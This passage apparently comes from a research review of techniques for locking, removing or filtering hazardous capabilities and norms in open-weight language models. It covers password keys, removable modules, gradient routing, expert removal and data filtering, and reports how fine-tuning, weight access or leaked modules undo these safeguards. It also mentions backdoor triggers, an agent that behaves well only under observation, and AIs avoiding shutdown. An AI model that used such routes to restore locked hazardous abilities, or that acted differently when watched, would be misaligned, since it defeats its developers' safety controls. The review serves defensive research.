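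Without inoculation, the trained models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in that format. With inoculation, most did so in 1% or fewer when the inoculation prompt was absent. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates, so a deployer who tried to forbid the behavior could trigger it. But the results varied widely between training runs, and after training with a differently worded inoculation prompt, only very similar wording revived the persona.

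Deleting a control token may not remove the bad mode, because the token may not have been the only cue for it. Sentences marked as bad also share topics, formats and styles, and the model can learn to recognize the bad mode from those. A special token may reduce this problem by giving the model a more reliable cue. It also has no synonyms or opposites that a deployer might write by chance. It is unclear whether these advantages matter in practice, because Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned finished models and did not study labels used throughout pretraining. They describe their setup as small-scale and artificial, though they expect similar problems wherever bad examples are diluted with good ones.

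The Gaperon trigger offers a little evidence that a switch planted in pretraining can respond to more inputs than its exact form. Putting its three Latin words in a different order worked at least 96% of the time, except for the full reversal, which worked 70% of the time. Shuffling its nine tokens stopped the trigger from working. Few users will type the three words by accident, however.

### Locks that depend on a secret

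A developer can also keep the switch but make it hard to find. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer certain questions only when the prompt contains a key made of ten randomly chosen tokens. One version restricted medical advice. The key is meant for people such as licensed doctors, who put it in the instructions before their questions. Across three models, the medical version correctly chose whether to answer or refuse at least 99.7% of the time.

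Such a key is practically impossible to guess. Llama 2, which Liu and colleagues used for two of their models, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵ possible keys. They tried ten random keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. They conclude that only the exact key works, but random keys are a weak test of this. Keys with one wrong token, or with the right tokens in a different order, would test it much better, especially since the Gaperon trigger still worked when its words were reordered.

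The developer and every authorized user share the same secret key, so one careless user can leak it. After a leak, the developer of a closed service would have to train the model to accept a new key, but could filter the old one out of prompts in the meantime. The developer could not change copies of the model that people had already downloaded. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed key is a limitation and call for strict measures against leaks.

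They did not test the key against someone who has the weights. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) states that passwords of this kind can be extracted from a model's weights and then shared. Khilar compared the weights of fine-tuned models with those of clean versions, without running the suspect models, and correctly identified a token from the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary cases. The models were small, with fewer than 400 million parameters.

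The comparison works less well against a carefully made key. Knowing one token of a random ten-token key would still leave more than 10⁴⁰ possibilities. The method also needs a clean version of the model from before the trigger was added. That version exists if someone fine-tunes a key into Llama 2, but not if a control token was there from the start of pretraining. Whoever plants the trigger can also train the model to hide it from this comparison, and Khilar had no success on any of the eight models trained this way.

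Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, whoever constructs the weights can hide a trigger that no efficient inspection will find. But hiding the key does not protect the abilities it locks. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered locked abilities without looking for the password, and someone with the weights could do the same to a model with a SudoLM key.

In *Locket*, the provider of a closed service checks which features a customer has paid for, then attaches adapters, small sets of extra weights that make the model refuse requests for the others. This requires no key. *Locket* reports that the locked models refused every ordinary request for a locked feature, and that attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time, including some by attackers who developed their prompts on their own copy of the locked model.

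This lock has no password for customers to share, so its security depends on keeping the weights secret. The underlying model has all its capabilities, and the adapters only restrict them. Someone who obtained the weights could run the model without the adapters, so this lock is weaker than a hidden key once the weights are out.

Protected hardware is meant to let a deployer run a model without becoming a weight holder. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the deployer only the encrypted file. Once a protected area of the deployer's processor proves that it is running approved software, the developer's server sends it the decryption key. The model runs inside that area, where the machine's owner should be unable to read or change the weights.

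The approved software can insert control tokens and filter prompts, as a provider's software does in a closed service, so a deployer who types a control token is in the same position as any other user. The developer and the protected chips hold the decryption key. The developer and the deployer also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the proof depends on keys that the manufacturer controls.

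This lock protects the model only while the weights stay encrypted. Anyone who extracts the decrypted weights from a single machine can copy them without limit, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer can replace a leaked key for future versions, but anyone who has both the old key and the old file can still open that file. Releasing the model this way also removes much of the usefulness of open weights, because deployers can examine or fine-tune the model only in ways the approved software allows.

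## Can a developer keep a removable module and release the rest?

A developer can publish most of a model's weights openly and keep back those in a removable module. Protected hardware instead requires the developer to hand over all the weights in encrypted form.

Withholding a module helps only if it holds nearly everything the developer wants to keep back and the other weights work well without it. Ordinary pretraining doesn't divide a network this way, because any document can change any weight.

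### Confining what a text can change

After processing a batch of text, the training procedure computes a gradient. For each weight, this gives the direction and size of the change that would make the text more probable. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to block parts of the gradient depending on the text. In simplified form, the change to a weight w after a text x is

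Δw = η × m(x) × g

Here g is the gradient for that weight, η is a constant that sets the speed of learning, and m(x) is a mask, usually 0 or 1. If the mask is always 1, this is ordinary training. If the developer sets the mask to 0 for every weight outside a chosen region when x is about virology, only that region learns from virology texts.

In one trial, Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from the one-fifth of stories that mention forests, trees or woodland. They used gradient routing, which directed the training updates from selected words in those stories to extra neurons, and then deleted those neurons. When every such story was labeled, filtering the stories out of the training data best withstood retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made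 the model worse at the other stories.

The reason seems to be an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. If a filter misses a forest story, the whole model learns from it. Under gradient routing, the extra neurons have already learned from the labelled forest stories, so they respond to an unlabelled one too and predict much of it correctly. This leaves less error for the other weights to correct.

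Absorption can also extend to related words. In another experiment, the team routed only the token "California" to one position in the model's lists of activations. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that position also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Absorption seems to depend on the module being switched on when unlabelled text passes through. The team didn't see it in DEMix, an older design that sends each text only through the block for its own label.

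### How much leaks past the mask

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method. Their version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), reserves a few units in every layer as the module and handles text according to its label:

| Text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Only the module |
| Labelled as wanted | All except the module | All except the module |
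| Unlabelled | All | All |

Training on the wanted text teaches the rest of the network to work without the module. Training on the unlabelled text can change any part of the network, so for that text the developer has to rely on absorption.

To measure the leak, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted material. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. After they deleted the module, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. The leak also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But Spanish and English share few words, which probably makes them easier to separate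 than two branches of science.

The team then tried to separate biology from the rest of English Wikipedia, using a model with 254 million parameters. Their labels covered whole articles, so they missed any biology in articles on other subjects. Deleting the module still removed more biology knowledge than filtering out the biology articles, and slightly more than a strict filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. But the model's general performance fell as much as if it had been trained with about 5% less computing power.

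Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned the stripped model on biology to test how quickly the knowledge returned. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology to match an unfiltered model, as did the strictly filtered model. That is about two-thirds of the biology in the training set, so an attacker would have to repeat much of the original training. A model treated with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) needed only 13 million tokens. RMU, released with the WMDP exam, fine-tunes a finished model so that hazardous text pushes its activations in a meaningless direction.

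Strict isolation makes the model less capable for the people who are meant to have the module. With the module in place, the SGTM model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model 15% of the way through training. Letting biology text update some of the shared weights made the full version much better, and deleting the module still removed much of that ability.

### One core, several modules

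The modular design by Roland and colleagues, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), makes that compromise adjustable and supports several modules at once. If E₁ is the core block of a layer, E₂ to E_N are its modules, and h is the list of activations that enters the layer, the output is

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The developer removes a module by deleting its block from every layer, which leaves the rest of the sum unchanged.

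A batch of virology text passes through the core and the virology module. The developer sets the probability that the batch also updates the core's shared weights; in the main trial it was 0.5. In tests on children's stories, raising this probability improved performance on the topics the model was meant to keep, but it also left more knowledge of the removed topics in the core. General text always updates the shared weights, and a randomly chosen module is occasionally switched on during this training so that the core learns to work with modules on or off.

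Roland and colleagues compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data. Let ℓ be a model's loss on some domain, which is the average of −log p over the tokens it has to predict. Let L⁻¹(ℓ) be the number of training steps after which the baseline had that loss. Then

compute ratio = L⁻¹(ℓ of the model) / L⁻¹(ℓ of the finished baseline)

If the baseline trained for 100,000 steps, a model that predicts virology as well as the baseline did at step 54,000 has a compute ratio of 0.54. The ratio should be close to 1 for a domain the developer keeps and as low as possible for one the developer removes.

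The main trial used models with 800 million parameters. They trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. The team tested five configurations, one with no restricted domain and one for each domain on its own. Roland and colleagues report these average compute ratios:

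| Method | General text | Domains kept | Domains removed | Removed domains after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five separate models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM (one model) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtered model plus adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

With its module removed, GRAM did almost as badly on a restricted domain as a model that had never been trained on that domain's texts, and it needed one training run instead of five. It did better than filtering on the domains it kept, probably in part because the team trained it on those texts three or four times as often. MaxEnt fine-tunes a finished model to spread its predictions evenly when given unwanted text. It seemed to remove the most knowledge, but further fine-tuning restored nearly all of it.

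The domains behind these averages differ widely. With only the virology module on, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. A model evidently learns a good deal about computer security from general papers and code, and deleting a module trained on security papers can't remove that knowledge.

Adapters may be the better choice for a developer planning a single public release. The developer trains the public model only on filtered text, then trains a separate adapter on the restricted text and keeps it private. In this trial, the public weights withstood fine-tuning somewhat better than GRAM's. GRAM works better when one customer needs several domains. With all four domains switched on, the compute ratio for virology was 0.95 with GRAM and 0.78 with adapters.

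### Larger models and missing labels

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping only virology. These are the compute ratios for the removed domains at three of the sizes:

| Parameters | GRAM | Filtering | GRAM after fine-tuning | Filtering after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
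| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

On the removed domains, GRAM performs about as well as filtering, and both fall further behind the baseline as the models grow. However, the larger models still do better on these domains in absolute terms than the smaller ones.

The test also exaggerates how much tamper resistance improves with model size, because the simulated attacker had about half a million tokens per domain at every size. That was about a fifth of the smallest baseline's pretraining data for each domain, but only about 0.2% of the largest's. An attacker whose data grew with the model would presumably recover more. The results for the 2-billion- and 5-billion-parameter models also come from single runs.

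All these figures are for the case where the developer has labelled every restricted document. In a separate trial with 400-million-parameter models, the team removed half of the labels. The filter treated unlabelled text as general, so the filtered model still learned the restricted domains, with a compute ratio of 0.85. GRAM trained on the unlabelled text with every module on, and its ratio was 0.60 after the modules were removed.

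Fine-tuning on the restricted domains shrank this advantage. GRAM's ratio rose to 0.76, while filtering's stayed at 0.85, so some of what absorption had removed was easy to restore. The missing half of the labels was also chosen at random, whereas a real classifier makes more systematic mistakes, such as overlooking hazardous passages in an unusual format. A module that had never trained on labelled examples in that format might absorb less from those passages. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a question for further research.

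### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

SGTM and GRAM have to be in place from the start of pretraining. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, work with models that have already finished it. Their method, REX, applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three open-weight models they used, has 256 such experts in each layer and picks eight. REX works as follows:

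1. In each layer, find the eight experts that the router favors most for hazardous text compared with general text. Copy them, and weaken the originals.
2. Train the router to send hazardous text to the copies. Meanwhile, train the original experts on general text with the copies switched off, so that they learn to manage without them.
3. Delete the copies, then apply a light round of RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains elsewhere.

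Hazardous text can update the copies during the second step, but in the Qwen3.5 biology run, the team set the copies' learning rate to zero. The copies therefore preserved the original experts' knowledge, some of which the originals lost.

The scores of Qwen3.5 on the WMDP biology questions show what each step does:

| Version of the model | WMDP biology |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% |
| After training, copies in place | 81.8% |
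| Copies deleted | 62.9% |
| Copies deleted, then cleanup with RMU | 32.4% |
| Copies put back after the cleanup | 80.8% |

The last two rows show the full and public versions of one model, which differ only in the copied experts. Deleting experts at random does not have this effect. On Intern-S2, another of the three models, removing the copies lowered the biology score to 64.3%, while removing the same number of original experts from each layer left it at 78.9%.

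However, deleting the copies accounted for about 20 points of Qwen3.5's fall from 83.2% to 32.4%. The other 30 came from the cleanup with RMU, a method that fine-tuning easily reverses.

### What happens after the download

Jin and colleagues argue that a released model should stay safe after fine-tuning, since people routinely fine-tune open-weight models. Their main result seems to meet that standard. After ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, the public version of Qwen3.5 scored 42.8%. A model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3% after fine-tuning on the same data.

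But they deleted the copies only after fine-tuning the full model. During fine-tuning, the router kept sending biology-related tokens to the copies, so much of the hazardous knowledge that the training restored went into the copies and was deleted with them. A downloader can't do the same without the copies. The 42.8% figure is for the model at release, after the developer's own post-training.

In the test that comes closest to a downloader's situation, Jin and colleagues deleted the copies, cleaned up with RMU, and then fine-tuned what was left on the same data. The model scored 63.0%, almost the same as its 62.9% before the cleanup, which suggests that fine-tuning undid the RMU but not the deletion. Intern-S2 shows the same pattern, with 64.6% after fine-tuning and 64.3% before the cleanup. The removal held up better on Gemma 4, the third model, which scored 55.7% after fine-tuning and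 70.2% before the cleanup.

Deleting the copies still helps after someone fine-tunes the model. When the team applied the same cleanup to the original Qwen3.5 without moving or deleting anything, fine-tuning brought it back to 78.8%, about 16 points higher than with the deletion.

None of these runs was a deliberate attack. The training data was a general mixture of instructions with the life-science material removed, so 63.0% is roughly what a well-meaning company might restore by accident. Fine-tuning on virology papers would probably restore more. The team also did not fine-tune the finished public model, which scored 42.8%, any further. The SGTM and GRAM experiments did include fine-tuning on the removed subject, but their models were much smaller, and the GRAM attacker had little data.

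### Shipped and withheld modules

If a developer publishes a complete GRAM model with the virology module off by default, anyone who downloads it can get the full model by changing one number from 0 to 1, with no training and no virology texts. Roland and colleagues also tested values in between and found that turning a module up gradually raised performance in its domain smoothly and left general performance unchanged. A company that runs a closed service could use these values to give customers partial access. In a downloaded model, the user chooses the setting for every module the developer included.

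If the developer removes the module before release, people who download the model don't get the module's weights. This is a greater obstacle than withholding a control token or password, which leaves the behavior in the published weights. Downloaders can still use whatever leaked into the shared weights, and they may be able to teach the model the rest again with their own data, as could anyone who downloads a filtered model.

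The developer can put the module back at any time. It can serve the full model to approved customers through an API while the public uses the version without the module. The developer can also publish the module later, for instance if its contents turn out to be harmless, but cannot take it back after that. It also cannot use the module to correct mistakes in the released part, such as a dangerous topic left in it.

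All of this depends on keeping the module secret. Once it leaks, anyone who can load a file can copy and use it. In the Qwen3.5 example, adding the missing experts to the public model would raise its score from 32.4% to 80.8% without any training. The file can also be small. Each module in the 800-million-parameter GRAM model has 49 million parameters, which take up about 100 megabytes at two bytes each. A module in the 5-billion-parameter model would take up about 700 megabytes.

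Changing the public weights a little may not be enough to make a stolen module useless. In the REX experiments, the team removed the copied experts, altered the rest of the model with RMU and then put the same experts back. On Qwen3.5 they worked almost as well as before. On Intern-S2 the full model's score fell from 79.4% to 61.9%, but ordinary fine-tuning raised it back to 78.6%. A leaked module would therefore probably work on copies that downloaders had modified slightly, perhaps after more training. Replacing the module would protect only future models.

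The risk of a leak rises with each copy of the module. If approved customers use the full model through an API, the module stays on the developer's machines. But a hospital or defense laboratory that has to run the full model on its own machines needs a copy of the module, which someone could steal or pass on.

### Modules that belong to someone else

A module's owner may be someone other than the developer. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), separate data owners contribute modules to a shared open language model. This could suit an owner who is willing to lend data but wants to be able to withdraw it.

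Suppose a newspaper contributes a module trained on its archive and later changes its mind. If the model runs only as a hosted service, the operator can delete the module and no customer can use it. If the module was part of a public download, the operator can remove it from the official version, but earlier copies will still contain it. The newspaper could ask the people who have those copies to delete the module, or perhaps bring a legal claim against them, but it may not be able to find them. It could still use its right to withdraw to keep the module out of future versions.

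Withdrawing the archive cleanly also requires that training on it changed only the module. With GRAM's settings in the main trial, about half of the archive's batches would also have updated the shared weights, and deleting the module would not undo those updates. Freezing the shared weights while the module trains would avoid this. To keep control after the model is released, the newspaper would also have to keep its module out of the download.

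### Entangled knowledge and untested norms

A module can hold only what a developer can separate from everything else. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of what someone needs to know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. If a developer removes only the most specific facts, the model may still be able to work them out from what remains. Removing more makes the model worse for legitimate users, such as clinics. In the Qwen3.5 example, the score on the biology and health subjects in MMLU fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while the score on other subjects fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%.

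A user can also paste the missing knowledge into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is, and they see removal as one layer of defense among several. They worked with small models and judged them by their loss, because the models were too weak for an exam like WMDP to give meaningful results.

Roland and colleagues also relied on loss, and they don't know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation between the core and the modules. REX provides partial evidence from a different design. After fine-tuning, the full and public versions of Qwen3.5 were still 39 points apart on WMDP biology, down from 48. Roland and colleagues describe GRAM as preliminary and note that Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied it to its production models.

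None of these teams tested a norm in a language model. A developer who wanted a module for abusive language would have to put the abuse in the module and the civil behavior in the core, because deleting the module would also delete any norm stored in it. Abusive text would also be harder to label than virology text, because the same words can be abusive in one conversation and friendly in another.

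*Gradient Routing* comes closest to testing a norm, using a small game in which an agent moves around a grid of 25 squares. The game ends when the agent reaches either the square marked as a diamond, which it should reach, or the one marked as a ghost, which it should avoid. The training procedure receives information about which of the two the agent reached in only some of the games, and the agent can tell in advance which squares are under observation.

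An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid ghosts that were under observation and to head for nearby ghosts that were not. Cloud and colleagues instead gave the agent two modules, one for diamonds and one for ghosts, and routed each observed game to the module for the kind of square the agent had reached. After training, they used only the diamond module. With 5% of squares under observation, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much observation.

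So gradient routing can separate behaviors as well as bodies of knowledge, at least in a very simple setting. It worked there because the diamond module could play the whole game by itself. Cloud and colleagues warn that a network will not always behave coherently after losing a module. A language model without its abuse module would still have to reply to angry users, and the game result is little evidence of how well it would do that.

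## How hard is filtering to reverse, and does it work for norms?

A filtered model has no removable module to steal or control token to type, so anyone who wants the missing material has to train the model on it. The protection therefore depends on how long that training takes and how much it costs. *Deep Ignorance* provides the main evidence, which concerns knowledge. There is less evidence on norms, and it is less favorable to filtering.

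### Keeping biology out of half a trillion tokens

O'Brien and colleagues needed a filter that used little enough computation to run over a huge collection of web pages. They had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 biology documents that accompany the WMDP exam, and a program then searched every training document for those terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of them and went directly into the training data. The rest could go on to a small classifier, which distinguished hazardous texts from those that merely used words such as "pathogen". Because the classifier processed only the flagged documents, it needed 0.83% of the computation used to train the model.

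The models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of richer scientific and instructional material. For the first phase, the team dropped every flagged document, 8.42% of the total, without using the classifier. For the second phase, they compared two filters. The strong filter again dropped every flagged document, 9.36% of the total, while the weak filter dropped only the 4.96% that the classifier confirmed. The classifier cleared almost half of the flagged documents, so the strong filter evidently discards a good deal of harmless science.

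Even so, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense and reading. They did no better than chance on WMDP biology questions when they had to rate each answer without seeing the other options. But the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a current model, since the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the standard biology questions, against 83.2% for Qwen3.5.

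### Why ignorance outlasts suppression

For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to finished models. This method trains small adapters so that hazardous text produces activations at right angles to the original ones, while other text is processed as before. A second version added latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's activations to bring out the unwanted knowledge and then trains the model to suppress it. Before any tampering, both versions did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice biology questions.

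Fine-tuning reversed that order. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on the WMDP biology documents for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and the filtered models held up better than the circuit-broken ones. Earlier defenses had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The team reports that filtering improved on post-training defenses by more than a factor of ten.

A second experiment, with harmless text, helps explain the difference. The team fine-tuned the same models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken models soon recovered their biology scores, but the filtered models did not. General encyclopedia articles are unlikely to have taught a model specialist virology, so the recovered knowledge must have been in the weights all along. Circuit breaking had disrupted the model's access to that knowledge, and almost any further training could restore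 it.

Suppression of this kind is one change that affects thousands of facts, so undoing it brings them all back at once. That also explains why a single good example could often unlock a password-locked model. A model that never learned the facts has no such change to undo. A paper about one virus teaches it mostly about that virus, and it has to learn the other facts from other papers.

Two kinds of attack did better against filtering than fine-tuning did. One adjusted the model's activations directly in several layers until the model answered 32 practice questions correctly. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model couldn't see the options, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect it brought out a skill at taking multiple-choice exams. The other put 16 solved questions in the prompt, and circuit breaking withstood it better than filtering did. Models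 with both defenses resisted both attacks better than models with filtering alone.

In addition to filtering, the team tried teaching the model false biology. They had another language model rewrite the WMDP documents with errors and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that text about biology, even when wrong, helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions.

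### The price for someone who has the data

*Deep Ignorance* concedes that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 in computing time, and concludes that someone with suitable data and the skill to use it could reverse the filter for under $100. Nearly all of the protection therefore comes from the cost of the data, which O'Brien's team estimates might be tens of thousands of dollars.

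Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in a case where the missing data was almost free to obtain. Protein language models learn to predict missing parts of amino-acid sequences, and public databases hold most of the relevant sequences. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded all viral proteins and their close relatives. As intended, filtering made predictions about viral proteins worse, especially in the larger models, and barely changed predictions about other proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 in the most expensive case.

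Training on data that a filter permits can also restore part of a skill. Fine-tuning the team's largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations. A general skill that related data also teach is probably harder to filter out than an isolated fact.

Two studies of language models used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. In the simpler version, the model reads the full text but learns only from the permitted tokens. It maximizes

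Σ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where mᵢ is 0 if a classifier marks token xᵢ as medical and 1 otherwise. In the stricter version, a placeholder also replaces the marked tokens in the input. With 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model that had used one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

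The stricter version also withstood fine-tuning best. Undoing it took 13 times as many medical tokens as undoing RMU, which scrambles a finished model's activations. Undoing ordinary document filtering took 1.5 times as many as undoing RMU, a far smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* reports for document filtering over circuit breaking.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found even less resistance. Its filtered model with 1 billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one after fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers. The models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood about three thousand times as much text. Much of the difference probably comes from how the models were tested. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, and fine-tuning on such papers quickly teaches their style and vocabulary. *Deep Ignorance* used the WMDP exam, which tests facts, and these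 take longer to learn.

*DETER* adds suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one reversed step on the removed medical documents to make them less probable. This raised the number of tokens needed to catch up from 100,000 to 2.09 million. The model's general predictions barely worsened, but it did somewhat worse on biology questions than with filtering alone.

The effect of model size is less clear. In experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues, filtering reduced ability in the removed subject more in larger models, before any fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi found about the same effect on medical questions at every size. Results on tamper resistance also conflict. In *DETER*, the text needed to undo plain filtering fell from 130,000 tokens at 113 million parameters to 100,000 at 1 billion, but with suppression it rose more than fivefold.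 The larger protein models needed more fine-tuning than the smaller ones. Nobody has run the comparison on a model near the frontier.

### Supplying the answer in the prompt

An attacker can also give the model the missing information in the prompt, without changing its weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, designed to be hard for a layperson without the abstract and trivial with it. Given the abstracts, the filtered models answered well. Circuit-broken models mostly could not answer, because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes the topic, wherever the information comes from. When the team fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, every defense failed.

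*Deep Ignorance* points out that anyone who can find the right passage can read it without a model's help. That is reassuring when the answer is in one abstract, but less so when a model can search for many documents and combine what it finds, as current models can. Partly for this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) advises developers not to rely on filtering alone, though it rates filtering among the most durable defenses available. It also argues, correctly, that a user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned, but the user can still teach the model that capability in the prompt or by fine-tuning.

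### Toxic text can make toxicity easier to correct

Filtering hazardous biology from a model's training data is hard to reverse because the missing material is hard to obtain and the model would have a lot to learn from it. A rule against abuse has neither protection, since examples of abuse are easy to find and a fluent model has little to learn from them. A few may be enough to show it that insults are wanted. This fits with what O'Brien's team suspects, that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests, more optimistically, that changes to the training data could shape both.

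Direct evidence is limited. O'Brien and colleagues attacked several models from *Safety Pretraining*, whose developers had filtered generally harmful text out of the training data. The filtered models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into misbehavior than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing examples of the unwanted behavior also elicited it. In the original experiments, training only on the safest text had made the model comply with more harmful requests. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never seeing unsafe patterns and so not learning how to respond to them. But their filter also removed useful information, so unfamiliarity with harm may not be the only cause.

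Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the idea by adding abuse on purpose. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its unrestrained language. They then corrected the models in several ways and measured the toxicity of what each one wrote, on a scale from 0 to 100:

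| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering finds the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activations away from it as the model generates text. Without correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it, but it was less toxic under every kind of correction. Steering helped less when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

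The proposed explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. It has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so their directions overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, scaled to length one, Li and colleagues define its entanglement as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

When a model's representation of toxicity overlaps heavily with that of an unrelated concept, suppressing one also disturbs the other. In a toy network, giving a rare concept more training data reduced its overlap with other concepts. Overlap was not measured in the larger models, but toxicity could be detected slightly more accurately from the activations of a model trained on 4chan data.

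Strong steering also damages the model's writing, so the fairest comparison is between models with similar damage. Medium steering raised the 4chan model's prediction error on ordinary text to 2.85, and strong steering raised the clean model's to 2.88. At those settings, the 4chan model had a toxicity score of 8.2 and the clean model had a score of 19.8.

These results support keeping some abuse in the data when the developer controls how the model runs, but they are much less informative about open weights. Anyone who holds the weights can switch the steering off and get the model that scored 49.5, which is worse than the clean model's 41.4. The clearer direction for toxicity might even help someone steer the model toward abuse. Li and colleagues tested attacks that append an optimized string to a harmful request. With strong steering, these succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan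 model and 46% against the clean one. But they did not try to fine-tune the corrected models back into abuse, so their experiments show that toxic data makes a norm easier to install without establishing whether it also makes the norm harder to remove.

Filtering knowledge doesn't seem to interfere with norms in the same way. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with the stricter version of token filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

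Rathi and Radford suggest that medicine is easy for a token-filtered model to recognize because its vocabulary is unfamiliar. Abusive text uses words the model has seen in harmless sentences, so the model needs examples to learn to judge the context. If so, a filtered model should also struggle to distinguish between two subjects it knows nothing about, which is what they found when they compared neurology with infectious disease.

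### Adding examples of good conduct

If a model must be trained on examples of bad behavior to recognize it, a developer might do better to add text than to remove it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on the norms an AI system should follow when its own interests appear to be at stake. They suspected that a model learns how to behave as an AI partly from what people write about AI, much of which describes machines that deceive or rebel.

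They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For the filtered model, a blocklist removed 9.3% of the main pretraining data, including most discussion of AI. Two other models were trained on the full data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. These documents included news stories, research papers and film summaries. The ones about good behavior often showed an AI considering a harmful action, such as avoiding a shutdown, and deciding against it.

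The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. The team wrote the synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and held the others back. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, meaning those that served the AI's own ends against its developers' intentions:

| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
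| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped with this norm, but adding good examples helped far more. The result on the held-out scenarios suggests that the model learned more than the answers to particular questions.

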